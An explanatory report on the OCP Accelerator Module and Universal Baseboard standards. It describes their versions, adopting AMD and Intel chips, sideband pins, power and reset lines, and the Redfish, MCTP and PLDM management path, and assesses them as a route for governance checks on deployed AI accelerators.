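# The OCP Accelerator Module and Universal Baseboard standards as a management path to AI chips

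## What are the OCP Accelerator Module and the Universal Baseboard, and which AI chips use them?

The OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) and the Universal Baseboard (UBB) are open hardware specifications for the part of a server that holds AI chips. The Open Compute Project (OCP), a nonprofit in which data-center operators and hardware makers share designs, publishes both. An OAM is a plug-in board that carries one or more accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do the heavy arithmetic of AI and scientific computing alongside a server's main processor. Up to eight OAMs plug into the UBB, a larger board that supplies them with power and links them to each other and to the rest of the server. AMD has built most of its large Instinct GPUs as OAMs, and Intel has used the module for its Gaudi line. Nvidia has its own module and board.

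These specifications mostly cover dimensions, connectors, power and cooling. They also cover management, meaning how a server reads a module's temperature, looks up its serial number or replaces its firmware. Operators need these functions for routine upkeep. A regulator or exporter might want some of the same information, for example to check whether a controlled chip is still with the buyer licensed to have it. Getting that information would be much easier if the same management path worked on several vendors' chips.

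### From the rack down to one accelerator

Servers sit one above another in a rack, a metal frame traditionally 19 inches wide. In an AI server of this kind, the host (the main processors and their operating system) loads data, starts programs and gives the accelerators their work. The accelerators sit on the UBB, commonly in two rows of four. Each OAM lies flat, with two connectors on its underside and the chip on top, beneath a heatsink or a cold plate. ServeTheHome's *This is the AMD Instinct MI350* (2025) has photographs of a recent example, in which AMD solders the package of compute dies and memory to the OAM board, and eight finished OAMs go onto one UBB.

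The server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that monitors and controls the hardware. It runs its own software and usually has its own network connection, so it keeps working when the host has crashed or is switched off. Many UBBs add a controller of their own. DMTF, an industry association that writes management standards, describes the usual arrangement in a non-binding informational paper, *Redfish Aggregation Guidance for Compute Expansion Modules* (2025). The UBB controller reports to the server's BMC, which copies that controller's records into its own so that the operator sees one machine. In the paper's example, an enclosure contains a UBB, which contains two OAMs.

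A request for an accelerator's serial number may therefore pass through two other computers on its way to the chip, and the reply returns through the same two. This is convenient for the operator, but an outsider who doubts the operator's word has to consider that somebody could alter the answer at either computer.

### Management and governance checks

Firmware is low-level software stored on a device that starts the device and runs beneath the operating system. The maker digitally signs each release with a private key that it keeps secret, and the chip uses a matching public key to check that the file is exactly the one the maker signed. A device has secure boot if it runs this check at every start and executes only firmware that passes. Whoever holds the private key decides what the chip will run, which is why firmware matters to anyone hoping to add a rule to a chip after its sale.

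A chip's firmware and sensors can be managed in-band or out-of-band. In-band management goes through the host's operating system, typically via the chip's driver. Out-of-band management runs from the BMC over separate low-speed wires, bypassing the host's operating system. For firmware updates, Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*, a draft of March 2023, requires the supplier to provide an in-band utility and the module to support a standard out-of-band method. Anyone with full control of the host can tamper with what in-band software reports. The out-of-band route avoids that weakness, though the BMC normally belongs to the same owner as the host.

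A governance check is a test or limit applied to an accelerator to verify or enforce a rule from a regulator, an exporter or an agreement. A check could test which physical chip is responding, roughly where it is, or whether it runs a firmware version that contains an agreed restriction. The verifier is the party that requests and judges the evidence.

There are few places to put such checks on chips already deployed. Nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip, but its maker can change its firmware, and a BMC can already communicate with it. Some of the data the checks need is already there. The r2.0 v0.75 draft requires that a management controller be able to read module information, which the draft lists as including the serial number and firmware version. With a path defined for all vendors, the verifier also wouldn't need a separate tool for every make of chip. Operators faced this problem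 first. Open Compute Project's *OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces*, a companion document on managing accelerators, says that vendors' management interfaces had little in common and that the differences delayed new systems.

The operators' case for a common management path applies only partly to verification. An operator wants accurate information about its own machines, but a verifier may be dealing with an owner who would prefer to give false information. These specifications were not designed to address that problem.

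### Versions, drafts and final texts

Engineers at Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft and Baidu wrote the first OAM specification. According to the acknowledgements in version 1.0, they first presented the idea on OCP's monthly calls in November 2018. Many accelerators were then PCIe cards, the format of ordinary add-in graphics cards. AI training spreads one job over many chips, which need fast links to each other, and linking a row of cards this way takes extra connectors and cables. The makers that abandoned the card format each chose a different shape. Meta's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules* describes the aim as a system that could take many kinds of accelerator with little or no redesign. The Open Compute Project estimated that integrating a new accelerator took 6 to 12 months at the time. It named Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Huawei among the firms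 collaborating on the specification.

The three companies contributed a first text of the module specification in March 2019 and version 1.0 that July. *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification v1.0*, by Zhao, Jin and colleagues, sets the module's size at 102 by 165 mm and its maximum power at 700 W on a supply of roughly 48 volts or 350 W on 12 volts. According to the Open Compute Project's *Inspur set to announce 21 OAM reference system in the upcoming*, a team led by Inspur, Hyve, ZT Systems and Inventec then wrote the accompanying UBB specification.

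The dates below come from the Open Compute Project wiki page for the working group, which is called Open Accelerator Infrastructure (OAI).

| Date | OAM | UBB | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2019 | v0.85 | | First contribution |
| 31 July 2019 | v1.0 | | Final |
| 30 January 2020 | | v0.42 | Draft |
| 30 June 2020 | | v1.0 | Final |
| 22 July 2020 | v1.1 | | Final |
| 23 February 2022 | v1.5 | v1.5 | Final |
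| 3 March 2023 | r2.0 v0.75 | r2.0 v0.5 | Drafts |
| 14 September 2023 | r2.0 v1.0 | r2.0 v1.0 | Final |

The change from OAM 1.0 to 1.1 is probably the important one for governance, although it looks modest. Version 1.0 had a chapter on communication with the system, with headings for sensors, firmware updates and power limits, but it had no heading for security. According to the wiki, version 1.1 added management and security requirements. Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Design Specification v1.5* (2022) followed nineteen months later, on the same day as UBB 1.5.

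The version numbers of the 2.0 texts are easy to misread. "r2.0" is the generation of the standard, and the "v" number after it is the state of the document. "OAM r2.0 v1.0" is the finished second-generation text of September 2023, not the OAM 1.0 of 2019. OCP's *2 March Incubation Committee Agenda & Notes* (2023) lists the updates to both base specifications, and the drafts are dated 3 March. The OAM draft has some flaws, including a broken cross-reference in the section on sensors. The wiki lists the September texts as released, together with a third specification for expansion beyond one UBB, and DMTF cites the final UBB text as a reference. Where a draft and a final text differ, the final one governs. A citation of "OAM 2.0" without the "v" number could refer to either the draft or the final text.

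The r2.0 v0.75 draft gives these main figures:

- The module measures 102 by 170 mm, a required dimension, which makes it 5 mm longer than in version 1.0.
- It draws up to 1,000 W from a supply of 44 to 59.5 volts.
- It has two Molex connectors of 688 pins each. The count follows from the stated mating force, at most 344 newtons in total and 0.5 newtons per pin.
- One or two links run to the host, and up to seven run to other modules.

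### Which chips use them

AMD is the clearest adopter. Its Instinct family brochure (AMD, 2025) lists the MI250, MI300X, MI325X and MI350X as OAM modules, and AMD sells the later ones in sets of eight on a UBB. AMD specifies the UBB version for its MI350X Platform, a "UBB 2.0 compatible" board of 417 by 553 mm launched on 12 June 2025. Some Instinct parts are not OAMs. The MI210 is a PCIe card, and the MI300A fits a processor socket, so a rule written for "MI300-series OAMs" would not cover the MI300A.

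AMD's accelerators have reached and then exceeded the 1,000 W limit in the March 2023 draft of the standard. AMD lists the MI350X at 1,000 W and the faster MI355X, also an OAM, at 1,400 W. The eight-GPU version of the MI355X in AMD's datasheet relies on direct liquid cooling.

Among Intel's chips, the evidence for OAM use is strongest for Gaudi2. Intel's *Habana Deep Learning Solutions Support OCP OAM Specification* (2022) states that the card complies with OAM 1.1 and describes servers from Wiwynn, Supermicro and Inspur with eight cards each. Trade descriptions usually put the later Gaudi 3 and the larger models of Intel's Data Center GPU Max in the same form factor. This is weaker evidence than a manufacturer's statement with a version number, which is the detail that matters most for questions about management or security.

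Chinese firms have been involved throughout. Baidu co-wrote version 1.0, Inspur helped to lead the UBB team, and the server maker H3C contributed to the r2.0 draft. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Open Acceleration Specification AI Server Design Guide (2023)* summarizes a 2023 guide for building large-model servers whose basic design is OAM modules on a UBB. This is good evidence that Chinese server makers can build for the standard, but it does not establish which Chinese accelerators ship as OAMs, or to which version. Anyone planning checks on those chips would have to determine that for each product.

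| Product | Form | In the OAM family? |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct MI250, MI250X | OAM | Yes |
| AMD Instinct MI300X, MI325X | OAM, eight on a UBB | Yes |
| AMD Instinct MI350X | OAM, eight on a UBB 2.0 | Yes |
| AMD Instinct MI355X | OAM, eight on a UBB, liquid-cooled | Yes |
| Intel Gaudi2 | OAM 1.1, eight per server | Yes |
| AMD Instinct MI300A | Processor socket | No |
| AMD Instinct MI210, MI350P | PCIe card | No |
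| Nvidia H100 for HGX servers | SXM module, eight on an HGX board | No |

Nvidia uses a similar arrangement, with eight of its SXM modules on a board called HGX, but an SXM module does not fit a UBB and an OAM does not fit an HGX board. In May 2022, though, Nvidia contributed a physical specification of the HGX H100 board to the OAI group. According to Open Compute Project's *NVIDIA Contributes H100 Tensor Core-based HGX Baseboard Physical Spec to OCP OAI*, the package contained the board's dimensions, drawings and input/output pin list, and the group planned to align UBB 2.0 with HGX "as much as possible". A server maker could then use one chassis, one power design and one set of management connections for either board. OCP called HGX the de facto standard at the time, so the convergence was mostly a matter of UBB moving toward HGX. For a verifier, a common approach across Nvidia and non-Nvidia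 servers is therefore more plausible between the BMC and the board than between the board and the chip.

### The move to whole racks

On 19 August 2024, less than a year after the final 2.0 texts, the OAI group received a notice acknowledging a marked drop in activity. The notice, kept in Open Compute Project's *OCP-SVR-OAI-Open_Accelerator_Infrastructure* (2023), the group's online repository, declared the original charter fulfilled and gave reasons why a third generation might not follow. New designs needed more power than OAM and UBB allowed. Engineers were designing whole racks instead of boards, often for a single large customer, and the links between chips varied by customer. Because those customers now shaped the designs, few would adopt a specification written without them. At the lower end, the power limits of PCIe cards were rising, and the cards could serve for GPUs under 1 kW,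 the range that the OAM then covered.

The writers called the trend towards customization "antithetical to what our community wants". They proposed a survey, a technical workshop, a set of use cases and a new roadmap.

The group's public record contains no new roadmap. In November 2025, Open Compute Project's *Open Accelerator Infrastructure* page still listed the same scope and the same two leads. The notice had warned that no successor could work without the big buyers, but the wiki lists both leads as employees of AMD, a supplier. One of them, Song Kok Hang, was at Meta when he co-wrote the March 2023 draft. OCP's focus has also shifted. Open Compute Project's *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI* (2026) announced work on wider racks, Ethernet links between accelerators and designs for whole clusters, but named no successor to the OAM.

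AMD's products have followed the path that the notice described. Its current flagship, the MI455X, goes into Helios, a 72-GPU rack design. AMD explains the change as moving the system's boundary from the eight-GPU server to the rack. The GPUs sit in 18 trays of four, alongside six trays of network switches, in Open Rack Wide, a double-width rack format that Meta brought to OCP. AMD's product page describes the open standards behind Helios in some detail but mentions neither OAM nor UBB, although the company had advertised UBB 2.0 compatibility for the MI350X a year earlier. The omission doesn't prove that AMD dropped the standards, but AMD would probably have mentioned them if it still followed them. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* reports that AMD also replaced the PCIe link to the host with its own Infinity Fabric. This is weak evidence of a departure from the standards, because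 the r2.0 v0.75 draft permits other protocols on that link. AMD expects the MI430X, from the same generation, in 2027, and its page gives no form factor for it.

In May 2026, AMD launched a smaller product, the MI350P, which is a PCIe card for ordinary air-cooled servers. The FPS Review's *AMD Launches Instinct MI350P* presented as a selling point that the card does not need OAM infrastructure. Intel's 2022 statement on Gaudi2 does not indicate what form the company's later rack-scale products take.

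OAM and UBB are therefore mainly a standard for chips already sold, and a large number of MI300- and MI350-series accelerators will presumably stay in service for years. That suits a proposal aimed at deployed hardware better than one aimed at future generations. Helios is also only a reference design. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* lists OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle among its adopters, and says the racks customers install can differ significantly from it. An outside verifier might therefore find different management hardware in two Helios-based racks with identical GPUs.

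The management standards are more likely to last than the board. A UBB controller reports to a server's BMC through Redfish, a web-style interface. AMD's software for monitoring power, temperature and health across the 24 trays of a Helios rack is also based on Redfish. DMTF published its guidance on UBB controllers in April 2025, eight months after the OAI notice. A check written for Redfish on an eight-GPU board could in principle also work on a rack, if the rack's controllers still expose the same data about each chip.

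## What physical connections link the baseboard to each accelerator?

Two connectors on the underside of an OAM carry everything that passes between the module and the UBB. The Open Compute Project's March 2023 draft, *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*, lists 1,376 pins, including 634 for ground, 512 for high-speed data links and 114 for incoming power. Another 61 carry low-speed signals, and 15 of those are test pins. Almost all the pins a baseboard controller can use to read or control an accelerator are among these 61.

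Some of these wires form buses, which carry messages and are useful only if both ends run firmware that handles the same message format. Others are control lines, where high and low voltage each have a fixed meaning. A "#" at the end of a signal's name means the signal is active when the voltage is low.

### The pin list

Directions in the table are from the module's side. The table compares the draft with the previous generation, the Open Compute Project's OAM 1.5 (2022). "Vref" is a voltage between 1.2 and 3.3 V that each module's supplier chooses.

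| Signal | Direction | Purpose | OAM 1.5 | OAM r2.0 v0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMBus data and clock, 3.3 V | Data both ways, clock in | Controller addresses the module | Required | Required |
| SMBus alert | Out | Module signals a condition to the controller | Optional | Unmarked |
| I2C data and clock, Vref | Data both ways, clock out | Module addresses other devices | Optional, with exceptions | Optional, with exceptions |
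| JTAG0, five lines | Four in, one out | Debugging | Required | Required |
| JTAG1, five lines | Four in, one out | Second debug port | Optional | Optional |
| UART, two lines | One each way | Serial console | Optional | Optional |
| MCTP over PCIe | Both ways | Management messages on the host data link | Optional | Optional |
| MNGMT_LINK0 and 1 | Both ways | Vendor-specific links between modules | Optional | Optional |
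| PRSNT0#, PRSNT1# | Out | Module is plugged in | Required | Unmarked |
| MODULE_ID, five lines | In | Number of the module's position | Required | Unmarked |
| HOST_PWRGD | In | Power enable | Required | Unmarked |
| MODULE_PWRGD | Out | Module's own power-up is complete | Required | Unmarked |
| PERST# | In | Reset | Required | Unmarked |
| WARMRST# | In | Warm reset | Optional | Optional |
| PWRBRK# | In | Emergency power reduction | Required | Unmarked |
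| PWRRDT#, two lines | In | Three levels of power reduction | Optional | Unmarked |
| THERMTRIP# | Out | Catastrophic overheating | Required | Unmarked |
| FW_RECOVERY# | In | Start in firmware recovery mode | Optional | Unmarked |
| DEBUG_PORT_PRSNT# | In | Debug connector on the baseboard is in use | Required | Unmarked |
| SCALE_DEBUG_EN | Out | Disconnects the baseboard's JTAG path | Optional | Unmarked |

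OAM 1.5 has a column that classes each signal as required or optional, but the 2.0 draft does not. Its pin list labels some pins "Optional" and leaves the others unmarked, and a separate table in its management chapter gives the status of the main buses. An unmarked pin is not necessarily required, since the serial port, the second I2C port and the warm reset are all unmarked in the pin list but optional elsewhere in the draft.

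The draft is therefore unclear about the status of the alert line, PWRRDT# and FW_RECOVERY#, all of which were optional in 1.5. The final r2.0 v1.0 text has its own pin list and may resolve this. A rule that cited only the draft would not guarantee that every compliant module has these lines.

### The buses

The 3.3 V SMBus port is the main management connection, and both OAM 1.5 and the 2.0 draft require it. SMBus and I2C are closely related buses with two wires, one for data and one for the clock signal that times the data. The specifications call the device that starts an exchange the master and the device it addresses the slave. On this port, the controller is the master and the module is the slave.

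If the port carries MCTP (Management Component Transport Protocol, a standard way of carrying management messages over several kinds of bus), both versions require the BMC to support master and slave modes. This implies that the BMC and module can switch roles, with the module starting some transfers itself. The pin lists show the clock as an input to the module, which fits poorly with this because a master drives the clock. However, the management chapters in both versions label the same port "Master/Slave". A baseboard designer would have to check the module supplier's documentation.

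The alert line lets a module signal a condition before the controller next queries the module. Without this line, the controller has to poll the module or rely on messages it sends unprompted.

The 2.0 draft also marks both two-wire ports as compatible with I3C, a newer and faster bus that can share wires with I2C. It describes the main port as "I2C/I3C/SMBus 2.0 compliant", which leaves unclear whether I3C support is required or optional for a module. OAM 1.5 doesn't include I3C, so a controller meant to work with both generations should start with SMBus.

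The module is the master on the second I2C port. This port is optional in both versions, except that both require it for scale-out (connecting accelerators beyond one board) and for reading the baseboard's inventory record. An accelerator with this port could in principle read which board it is plugged into. The five MODULE_ID lines give only the module's position on the board. The baseboard wires them to a fixed pattern, so a different accelerator in the same position would receive the same number.

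JTAG is a test port through which engineers can read a chip's registers and memory. Both versions require one such port, but they also require that intrusive debugging be off for remote access, which limits how deeply an outside verifier could see into the accelerator. They recommend that only physical access or a cryptographically authorized token turn it back on. The two debug signals in the table support these restrictions. DEBUG_PORT_PRSNT# indicates to the module that somebody is using the physical debug connector, and the module can use SCALE_DEBUG_EN to cut off the baseboard's JTAG path.

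The optional serial port provides a text console at 115,200 baud. MCTP over PCIe, also optional, has no pins of its own and shares the fast link between module and host. Both versions allow a module to use another protocol on that link, but such a module would presumably lose this management route. The SMBus port is the only message bus for routine management that both versions require.

OAM 1.5 routes the management links between modules in a ring when the host link is PCIe, with link 0 on one module wired to link 1 on the next. The links are generally optional, but OAM 1.5 notes that some modules need them. The vendor decides what they carry, and the traffic does not have to pass through a baseboard controller. The 2.0 draft keeps the pins as optional but drops the guidance on the ring.

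Both versions supply modules only in S0, the state in which the server is fully on, and make the sensor interface available only then, so out-of-band management still depends on the module's main power. When a module is unpowered, the board has only the two presence lines, which OAM 1.5 ties to the management chip's standby supply so that they work before the module is on. Each line is a 1,000-ohm resistor to ground, so it shows that something occupies the connector but doesn't identify it.

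### Power, reset and recovery lines

HOST_PWRGD is the module's power-enable signal. The baseboard drives it high once its supply voltages are stable, and the module's voltage regulators then switch on. PERST#, which comes from the PCIe standard, holds the module in reset while low. These two lines let the baseboard keep an accelerator from running any firmware it contains.

PWRBRK# also comes from PCIe. The baseboard pulls it low in an emergency, and the module cuts its power draw. In an example from OAM 1.5, a module that needs at least 44 V for full power can keep running at 40 to 44 V if the baseboard pulls PWRBRK# low.

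The two PWRRDT# lines offer finer control:

- With both lines high, the module runs at normal power. This is the default.
- Pulling line 0 low selects the first level of reduction.
- Pulling line 1 low selects the second level.
- Pulling both low selects the third level, the maximum reduction.

OAM 1.5 and the 2.0 draft assign no wattage to these levels and leave the details, including how far the power falls, to each product's specification. The wires are the same for every vendor that fits them, but an instruction to "reduce to level 2" has no set effect on computing speed, since it might cut power modestly on one vendor's module and severely on another's. These lines still matter because they and PWRBRK# are the only out-of-band means of limiting power that the two texts spell out. For power capping, both recommend only that the supplier provide an in-band tool.

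Resistors on these lines set their default state when nothing drives them. In OAM 1.5, a resistor on the baseboard pulls HOST_PWRGD low, so the module stays off unless the board enables it. Resistors on the module pull PWRBRK# and both PWRRDT# lines high, so an undriven line means full power. Someone could therefore defeat a power limit set over these lines by disconnecting them. The 2.0 draft leaves out most of the resistor values but keeps normal power as the default.

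THERMTRIP# is a signal from the module to the baseboard. The module pulls it low in a catastrophic thermal event and holds it low until the baseboard switches the supply off and on again. Both versions of the specification recommend that the module then shut down all its internal power rails, and that the baseboard stop the module's clocks, release its control inputs and cut its power. Version 1.5 requires the pin but not these responses.

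FW_RECOVERY# starts the module in a firmware recovery mode when low. Both versions require a way to restore corrupted firmware, but version 1.5 doesn't require it to use this pin.

### What changed between OAM 1.5 and 2.0

The 2.0 draft makes fairly small changes to the management wiring. Its main addition is I3C. It also removes 14 optional lines that a module could use to manage two sockets for external cables, moves THERMTRIP# from one connector to the other, and changes the debug-presence line from 3.3 V to Vref.

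The distance between the two connectors grew from 102 to 107 mm, so a module of one generation cannot plug into a board made for the other. The main supply grew from 16 pins to 100 so it could carry up to 1,000 W instead of 700 W. The 12 V supply became optional. Test equipment that sits between the module and baseboard would need a separate version for each generation, but software that uses only the SMBus port could in principle work with both.

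The OAM 1.5 pin list probably also describes modules built to version 1.1. According to the revision history in OAM 1.5, a team rewrote the management and security chapter for version 1.1 in June 2020. The only changes listed for 1.5 are a new power-off diagram, an updated connector and support for faster data links. Intel's Gaudi2, which follows OAM 1.1, should therefore have much the same management signals, though each optional pin would need checking.

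### What the UBB adds between controller and module

The OAM specifications leave much of the baseboard's wiring undefined. Both versions recommend that the board connect the module's signals to "the appropriate circuitry depending on the required feature sets", so a module might have a working alert line or PWRRDT# lines that its baseboard leaves unconnected.

The module's signals use two voltages, 3.3 V and Vref, and Vref differs between suppliers. From this we can infer that a board that accepts several makes of module needs circuits to convert between Vref and the controller's own voltage. The module outputs its Vref on two pins, and baseboard components can use it as a reference.

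A controller has to address each of up to eight identical modules separately. The board could give each module its own bus, or use a switch chip that connects one module at a time. SMBus also has a protocol for assigning addresses to devices that share a bus, and both OAM versions list it among the means of communication. Neither version requires a particular arrangement. Something must also drive the power and reset lines in the right order. Server boards commonly use a small programmable logic chip for this, but the OAM texts don't specify a part.

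A governance check would depend on whether the UBB has its own controller. DMTF describes a UBB controller, which is a usual arrangement, but OAM does not require one. OAM 1.5 and the 2.0 draft both describe the device connected to the modules by the sideband wires as a "Management Controller (MC) or Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)", so the server's own BMC could connect to the modules directly.

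The OAM texts alone don't show whether UBB 1.5 or UBB r2.0 requires a controller, which of the module's optional signals the board must route, or which chips must sit along the path. These points remain unknown here, and they affect how many devices could alter a reply before it reaches a verifier. Any firmer rule would most naturally be in the UBB specifications, but even those might not settle these points for a particular server. The base specifications are meant to let vendors write their own, more detailed design specifications and build products from those, according to the August 2024 notice in the Open Compute Project's online repository.

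The OAI group planned to treat management separately. Its wiki page lists "Security, Control, and Management" as one of nine parts of its scope. But the released 2.0 specifications cover only the module, the UBB and expansion beyond it, and none of the five workstreams is about management.

*OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces*, also from the Open Compute Project, provides some of the missing detail. It covers PCIe cards and UBB designs, with Nvidia's HGX as its example of a UBB design. The Open Compute Project planned to base the physical design of UBB 2.0 on HGX, but the two boards may still have different controllers or route the sideband wires differently.

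### One power-up, in order

The sequence below is the same in OAM 1.5 and the 2.0 draft. Both recommend that designers follow it and also check each module's own specification.

1. The baseboard brings up its 48 V and 3.3 V supplies, and 12 V if the module uses it. It leaves the module's low-speed inputs undriven, apart from those that the sequence itself needs, and holds PERST# low.
2. Once every supply voltage is within its limits, the baseboard drives HOST_PWRGD high.
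3. The module's regulators switch on and its internal voltages rise. The baseboard starts the reference clocks, which time the data links.
4. When all its internal voltages are within their limits, the module drives MODULE_PWRGD high.
5. The baseboard waits at least 100 milliseconds and then releases PERST#, which takes the module out of reset.
6. If the board uses the optional WARMRST# line, it releases that at the same moment or later.

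Every condition in this sequence is electrical or timing-based. The baseboard does not have to read a serial number, check a signature or confirm a firmware version before it releases the reset. A module with forbidden firmware would go through the same six steps as any other, unless its own secure boot stopped it.

The 100 milliseconds are a minimum, however, and neither version sets a maximum, so a baseboard could hold PERST# low for longer while a controller examined the module and still follow the sequence. The controller could learn something in that time only if the module responds on its SMBus port while in reset, and neither version specifies whether it does.

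## How do management messages travel from the operator to an accelerator?

An operator's software does not use the sideband wires directly. It sends a request over the network to the server's BMC, and the request changes format at least once before it reaches the module. Three DMTF standards cover most of the route:

- **Redfish** covers the network side. Software requests a web address and gets back a structured text record, or sends a record to change a setting.
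- **MCTP** carries messages between controllers and devices inside the server.
- **PLDM** (Platform Level Data Model) defines what many of those messages contain, such as a request to read a sensor.

DMTF's *Platform Management Communications Infrastructure (PMCI)* (2024) compares MCTP to TCP/IP, which moves data across the internet, and PLDM to the application-level protocols that run on top of TCP/IP.

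### One temperature reading, step by step

Suppose the operator wants the temperature of one GPU, and the UBB has its own controller. The exchange could go like this:

1. The operator's software logs in to the server's BMC and requests the Redfish record for the GPU's temperature sensor.
2. The BMC requests a fresh copy of that record from the UBB controller, also in Redfish, over a network link inside the server.
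3. The UBB controller looks up which module and which sensor number the record refers to. Suppose it is sensor 10 on GPU 1.
4. The controller puts a PLDM request for sensor 10 into an MCTP packet and sends it to the module over the SMBus port.
5. The module's firmware reads the sensor and returns a number in a PLDM response.
6. The UBB controller converts the number to degrees Celsius and updates its Redfish record. The BMC copies the record and sends it to the operator.

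Either controller could also answer from a stored value, in which case the operator gets a slightly old reading.

The module's own message goes no further than the UBB controller. The operator receives a new record that one controller writes and another copies. This is adequate for a temperature reading, but a verifier who distrusts the server's owner would need evidence that can still be checked after the message is rewritten, such as a signature made by the accelerator itself. A separate standard called SPDM covers such signatures.

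### Two specifications for the two halves of the route

The OAM specification covers the half of the path between a controller and the module. The March 2023 draft, OCP's *Open Accelerator Infrastructure (OAI)* base specification r2.0 v0.75, requires modules to support PLDM for error reporting, module information and out-of-band firmware updates. It requires either PLDM or IPMI, an older management standard, for sensor discovery. A compliant module could therefore offer its temperature sensors only through IPMI, which would change steps 4 and 5. A controller meant for any vendor's modules would need to support both standards.

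The companion document *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* covers the half of the path between the server's BMC and the UBB. It came out of an effort that Microsoft announced with AMD, Google, Meta and Nvidia at OCP's 2023 summit. Converge Digest's *OCP targets standard for GPU management* (18 October 2023) reported that the first specifications covered firmware updates, interfaces and hardware reliability.

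Four of the six authors named in the Open Compute Project's early version 0.5 are from Nvidia, with one each from Microsoft and Google. Only those three companies signed its contribution license. None of them signed the OAM r2.0 v0.75 draft, whose signatories include AMD, Intel and Meta. The two halves of the route therefore started with separate groups of companies, which may explain some of the mismatches between the halves.

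The groups have since moved closer. In *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases*, Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu speak for a working group of all five companies, whose contributions they describe as equal. The presenters come from AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Version 0.5 expects every UBB, Nvidia's HGX included, to have its own management controller, a point that the OAM texts leave open. The interface between that controller and the server's BMC is split as follows:

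| Function | Interface to the UBB in version 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Basic identification of the board | Memory chip on the board |
| Most monitoring and control | Redfish over a network link |
| Fast power and temperature readings | MCTP and PLDM over I2C or I3C |
| Firmware updates | Redfish |
| Attestation | SPDM, controlled through Redfish |

The fast path exists because the server has to adjust its fans and power quickly. On such a board, the BMC could read the temperature in the example over PLDM instead of Redfish.

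Version 0.5 defines what a UBB's controller must offer to the rest of the server, but not how the controller exchanges messages with the accelerators on its own board. The module specification defines much of that exchange for OAMs, and Nvidia defines it for HGX. An operator can therefore manage both boards through the same interface even if the boards use completely different messages internally.

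The two specifications don't fully match. The OAM draft requires PLDM for module information, while version 0.5 stores the UBB's basic identification in an IPMI format on a memory chip of at least 512 bytes. The OAM draft also sets no minimum edition for the PLDM standards, and its link for firmware updates leads to edition 1.0.0, while version 0.5 calls for 1.2.0 or later. A module could therefore meet the OAM draft and still lack a feature that a BMC built to the newer edition uses.

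The specification has reached at least version 0.9, which DMTF's April 2025 guidance on UBB controllers cites. The guidance states that UBBs follow the specification but gives no test results to support this. Raineri and Ramachandran (2025), in *Aggregating the Redfish Model for Expansion Modules*, then announced an OCP workstream called System GPU Management, which is to standardize Redfish management for all platforms with GPUs and build on the existing group's work. The details of version 0.5 given here may have changed since, and a rule that relied on these interfaces would have to name a version.

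### How Redfish represents the board and its modules

A Redfish service arranges its records in a tree that starts at the address /redfish/v1. The Open Compute Project's version 0.5 includes a diagram of the tree that a UBB controller should offer. Three branches matter most here:

- "Chassis" contains the physical parts. One record, labeled UBB, represents the whole accelerator assembly, and a record labeled OAM_X represents each module.
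- "Systems" contains the computing parts, including each GPU and its memory.
- "Managers" contains the controllers.

One accelerator therefore appears in at least two places, as a module under Chassis and as a processor under Systems. Anyone writing a check would have to specify which record the check should read.

Many records also have a "Location" field, which gives a part's position in the hardware. In the example in version 0.5, the location is "Backplane 3, Slot 4" and "Port 1". Cloud companies require this field because they use it to match a record to a physical part in their data centers. It does not indicate the building or the country, so it is not what a regulator would want for export control.

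The server's BMC then has to merge the UBB's tree into its own, and DMTF's guidance describes how to handle each branch. Under Chassis, the BMC copies the UBB and OAM records and adds links showing that the server's enclosure contains the UBB. It also copies the records under Managers. Both controllers may be named "BMC", so in DMTF's example it renames the UBB's controller "UBB-BMC". Under Systems, the BMC moves the GPUs into the server's existing record, next to its main processors.

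Vendors differ in whether they leave the UBB as a separate system or merge its GPUs into the main one. Raineri and Ramachandran illustrate this with two hypothetical vendors. The processor record for GPU1 would be under /redfish/v1/Systems/UBB if the UBB is separate, and under /redfish/v1/Systems/1 if its GPUs are merged. DMTF's non-binding guidance favors merging. Software that searches the tree can handle both arrangements, but a check with a fixed address would fail on one of them.

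Intel's *Redfish Data Model for Gaudi 3* instead puts each OAM's serial number in a list of assemblies under the chassis record. A program can read the number through standard Redfish, but might miss it if it looks for a separate chassis record for each OAM.

DMTF doesn't expect the BMC to pass on everything. The UBB controller may have its own user accounts and login sessions, which DMTF's guidance treats as internal to the server. The BMC uses them to connect to the controller but doesn't offer them to outside users, so a verifier with an account on the BMC would still depend on the BMC to relay each request.

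### How MCTP finds a module

Each device on an MCTP network has an endpoint ID, a one-byte address. According to the Open Compute Project's version 0.5, the cloud company's BMC is the "topmost bus owner" and allocates all the IDs. A device that connects two or more buses can act as a bridge. The BMC gives the bridge a pool of IDs, and the bridge assigns them to the devices behind it. A UBB controller with one bus to the BMC and others to the modules would fit this description.

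The BMC runs discovery when the server's power comes on, after a power cycle, after the BMC itself resets, or when a device sends a "Discovery Notify" message. In outline, discovery of one device works like this:

1. The BMC or a bridge assigns the device an endpoint ID.
2. It asks which versions of MCTP the device supports.
3. It asks which types of message the device accepts, such as PLDM or SPDM.
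4. If the device uses vendor-defined messages, it asks which ones.

Version 0.5 requires devices to accept the first three of these commands, and the fourth if they use vendor-defined messages. A device should be ready within 60 seconds of power-on, and discovery typically finishes before the host's operating system has started. A controller could therefore examine an accelerator before the host gives it any work, but the discovery procedure does not make the host wait for the result.

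Like the MODULE_ID number, an endpoint ID does not identify a particular chip, and a replacement module could receive the same ID. MCTP has a command that returns a universally unique identifier, but version 0.5 requires it only for devices connected to more than one bus.

Each MCTP packet has a four-byte header containing the sender's and receiver's endpoint IDs, markers for the start and end of a message, a packet sequence number, and a tag that links a response to its request. These fields let a controller split a long message into packets and let the receiver reassemble it. The header has no signature, so a device along the path could alter a packet unless the message inside has its own protection.

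### What PLDM messages contain

DMTF divides PLDM into types, each with its own specification. These are the ones most relevant to accelerators:

| PLDM function | Use |
|---|---|
| Base (Type 0) | Find out which PLDM functions a device supports |
| Monitoring and control (Type 2) | Read sensors and change settings |
| FRU data | Read the manufacturer, part number and serial number |
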